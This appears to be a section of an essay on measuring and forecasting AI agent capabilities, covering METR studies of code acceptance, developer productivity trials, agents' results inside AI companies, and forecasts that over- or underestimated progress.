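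### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In programming, researchers can compare the two standards on the same piece of work. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its solutions passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none was ready to merge into the project. They lacked documentation or tests of their own, or the code was poor. The solutions that passed still had some value, since a person could have fixed each one in under half an hour on average.

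In a later study, METR asked maintainers, who decide what enters a project, to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench, the test of fixing reported problems in real software. The maintainers would have rejected about half of these solutions, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives poor code quality and broken conventions as the reasons. If a model passes 80% of the problems and maintainers accept half of the passing solutions, about 40% of its attempts are usable.

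The share of passing solutions that reviewers accepted rose from none in the earlier study to half in the later one. Newer models in the later study may explain part of the rise, but the tasks and reviewers also differed. Both studies put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas human programmers can revise their work after review and resubmit it. An agent that could respond to a maintainer's comments might well get much more of its code accepted, though this would take more of the maintainer's time.

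### Do agents make people faster?

In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for years, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* presents this slowdown alongside the rising time horizons of the same period.

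These developers knew their projects extremely well, which left an agent little to add. But people normally know their own work well, and METR bases its horizons on comparisons with people who are new to the task. A model can therefore match a newcomer at a two-hour task and still slow down someone who would have done it in 40 minutes.

In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks likely to show the largest gains. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

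METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up from a few months of model progress. The study was a pilot, and its task belongs to the checkable end because running time is easy to measure. It didn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

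The slowdown of early 2025 therefore disappeared, probably within a year. Nobody has shown that training aimed at experienced developers' own projects caused this, and better general coding ability may be enough to explain it. Among these studies, the slowdown is the best candidate for a gap that closed without targeted training.

### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies now publish figures on how agents perform in the companies' own research. The tasks involved are closer to the middle of the distribution than benchmark tasks are, because they arise from the work and weren't written to be gradable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that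 runs a finished model for users. A forecaster who classed all programming as easy for agents would have expected the reverse.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting that goal is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the definition sets no minimum success rate and human direction can rescue a task that would otherwise fail.

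Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such figures with extrapolations from METR's chart. He estimates that, by extrapolation, the best model on September 1 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The real horizons he derives are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, which are shorter by factors of 133 and 177.

Naam's comparison overstates the gap with METR's own results. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of that, a little under 7 hours. That is about 34 times OpenAI's figure and 45 times Google's. These ratios are still very large, and they are close to the 33 and 41 that Naam gets when he compares like models.

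At 50% reliability, the gap is much smaller. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours probably has a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. So agents fail fairly often on OpenAI's internal tasks even when the task is short, and length explains less of the failure than in METR's suite.

One reason could be that some of the tasks were impossible, an objection Naam lists among the replies to his essay. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. An agent then needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which halves its 80% horizon if the slope is 1. If 19% are impossible, it needs almost 99% of the others, and the horizon shrinks by a factor of 20. The same 19% would reduce the 50% horizon by only about two-fifths. So if many real tasks are impossible or badly described, we would expect a huge gap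 at 80% and a moderate one at 50%. People have to deal with such tasks too, for example by asking someone for the missing file, so a forecast about the whole job should include them.

Agents with this record can still speed up research a good deal. Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher spends 15 minutes checking each result and then does the failed tasks alone. If the checks catch every failure, the average task takes 0.25 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75 hours of the researcher's time, so the work goes about 1.7 times as fast.

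Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes a METR assessment which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. Mowshowitz notes that this is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025. Naam finds that the same scenario overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold. Both can be right, because a company's research can speed up long before its agents are reliable without supervision. But Anthropic had METR redact some of the most important evidence, so outsiders can't examine the acceleration as closely as OpenAI's task results.

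### Forecasts that expected too much

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, the standard version of SWE-bench, for the beginning of 2026. They drew a straight line through the best models' ratings in Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, and extended it to the target date. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the projected rating into a benchmark score. When they tried the method on earlier models and other benchmarks, its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points.

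Pimpale and colleagues forecast 87% for the best agents and 54% for models with only simple tools. By the deadline, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 81%, or about 74% with simple tools. The first forecast was six points too high, well within the method's usual error, while the second was 20 points too low. Models had come to need specialized tools much less. The researchers had warned that their method ignored the recent gains from letting models reason for longer and might be too cautious.

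This forecast was largely successful. It used earlier results on one test to predict later results on the same test, so it didn't depend on inferring the middle from the ends. The method could not have predicted that maintainers would reject half the solutions that passed.

*AI 2027* expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, put the best score that month at 75%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled arguments he had found reasonably strong for very fast progress, such as an eight-hour time horizon by that August. The actual horizon was a little over two hours. METR measured one above eight hours in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, about half a year later than in the fast scenario.

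Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, judged that the share was closer to 40%, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. He attributed the forecast's error mainly to how slowly organizations adopt new tools. A commenter pointed out that Amodei might have meant only Anthropic. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the forecast was too early for them and further off for everyone else.

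### Forecasts that expected too little

In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, by then a METR employee, she revised her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of the best model in January, though the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the individual tasks. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person over eight hours, each at least once. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

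The 27 hours METR measured in November is much closer to the forecast she abandoned than to the one that replaced it. The comparison isn't entirely fair to her, because she was guessing about tasks like those in the old suite and METR used harder ones. The old suite has too few tasks of that length to test her forecasts. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff had put the chance of passing 16 hours in 2026 at 68% and of passing 32 hours at 29%, which also looks sensible so far.

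Cotra also gave a reason why progress could soon become hard to measure in hours. If many large software projects are a series of tasks lasting a few weeks each, an agent that could consistently do 80 hours of work might make progress on a project of any size. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could do without knowing the whole project might take two months.

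Other forecasters expected the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated growth at tenfold a year and predicted that the slowdown would probably come in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of the computing budget. METR's November figure of one doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year. The slowdown didn't come in 2026, but it could still come in 2027.

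Some doubters went further, concluding from agents' failures at ordinary work that language models would never get much better at it. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, predicted that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" and would probably not lead to solving mathematics. It claimed that software agents broke down once a program became complex enough, and that they were no better at staying on target over a long task than models of the GPT-3.5 era. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of about an hour by then, while GPT-3.5's had been under a minute.

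The port of Bun contradicts the claim about complex programs, at least where an existing program defines the goal. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes far beyond what the essay led its readers to expect, though it doesn't mean that mathematics is solved. Ruthenis had written that if mathematics were solved, the rest of the predictions might fail too. In September 2025, after using newer models for mathematics and coding, Ruthenis was surer than ever that they would not lead to general intelligence.

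The claim about verification has held up better, but only in a weaker form. METR's judgment tasks and the record inside OpenAI both show that agents do worse on work that is hard to check. However, METR found that agents were improving on those tasks too, and scores on GDPval, which relies on human judges, rose from 48% to 83% in half a year. The essay wrongly treated poor performance as evidence that agents could not get much better.

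Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, made the same mistake over a shorter period. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to some disappointment, he wrote that the idea of imminent general AI was "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz objected that the model was on trend. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days that year. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 25 hours by November 20, 2026, and METR reported up to 27 hours.
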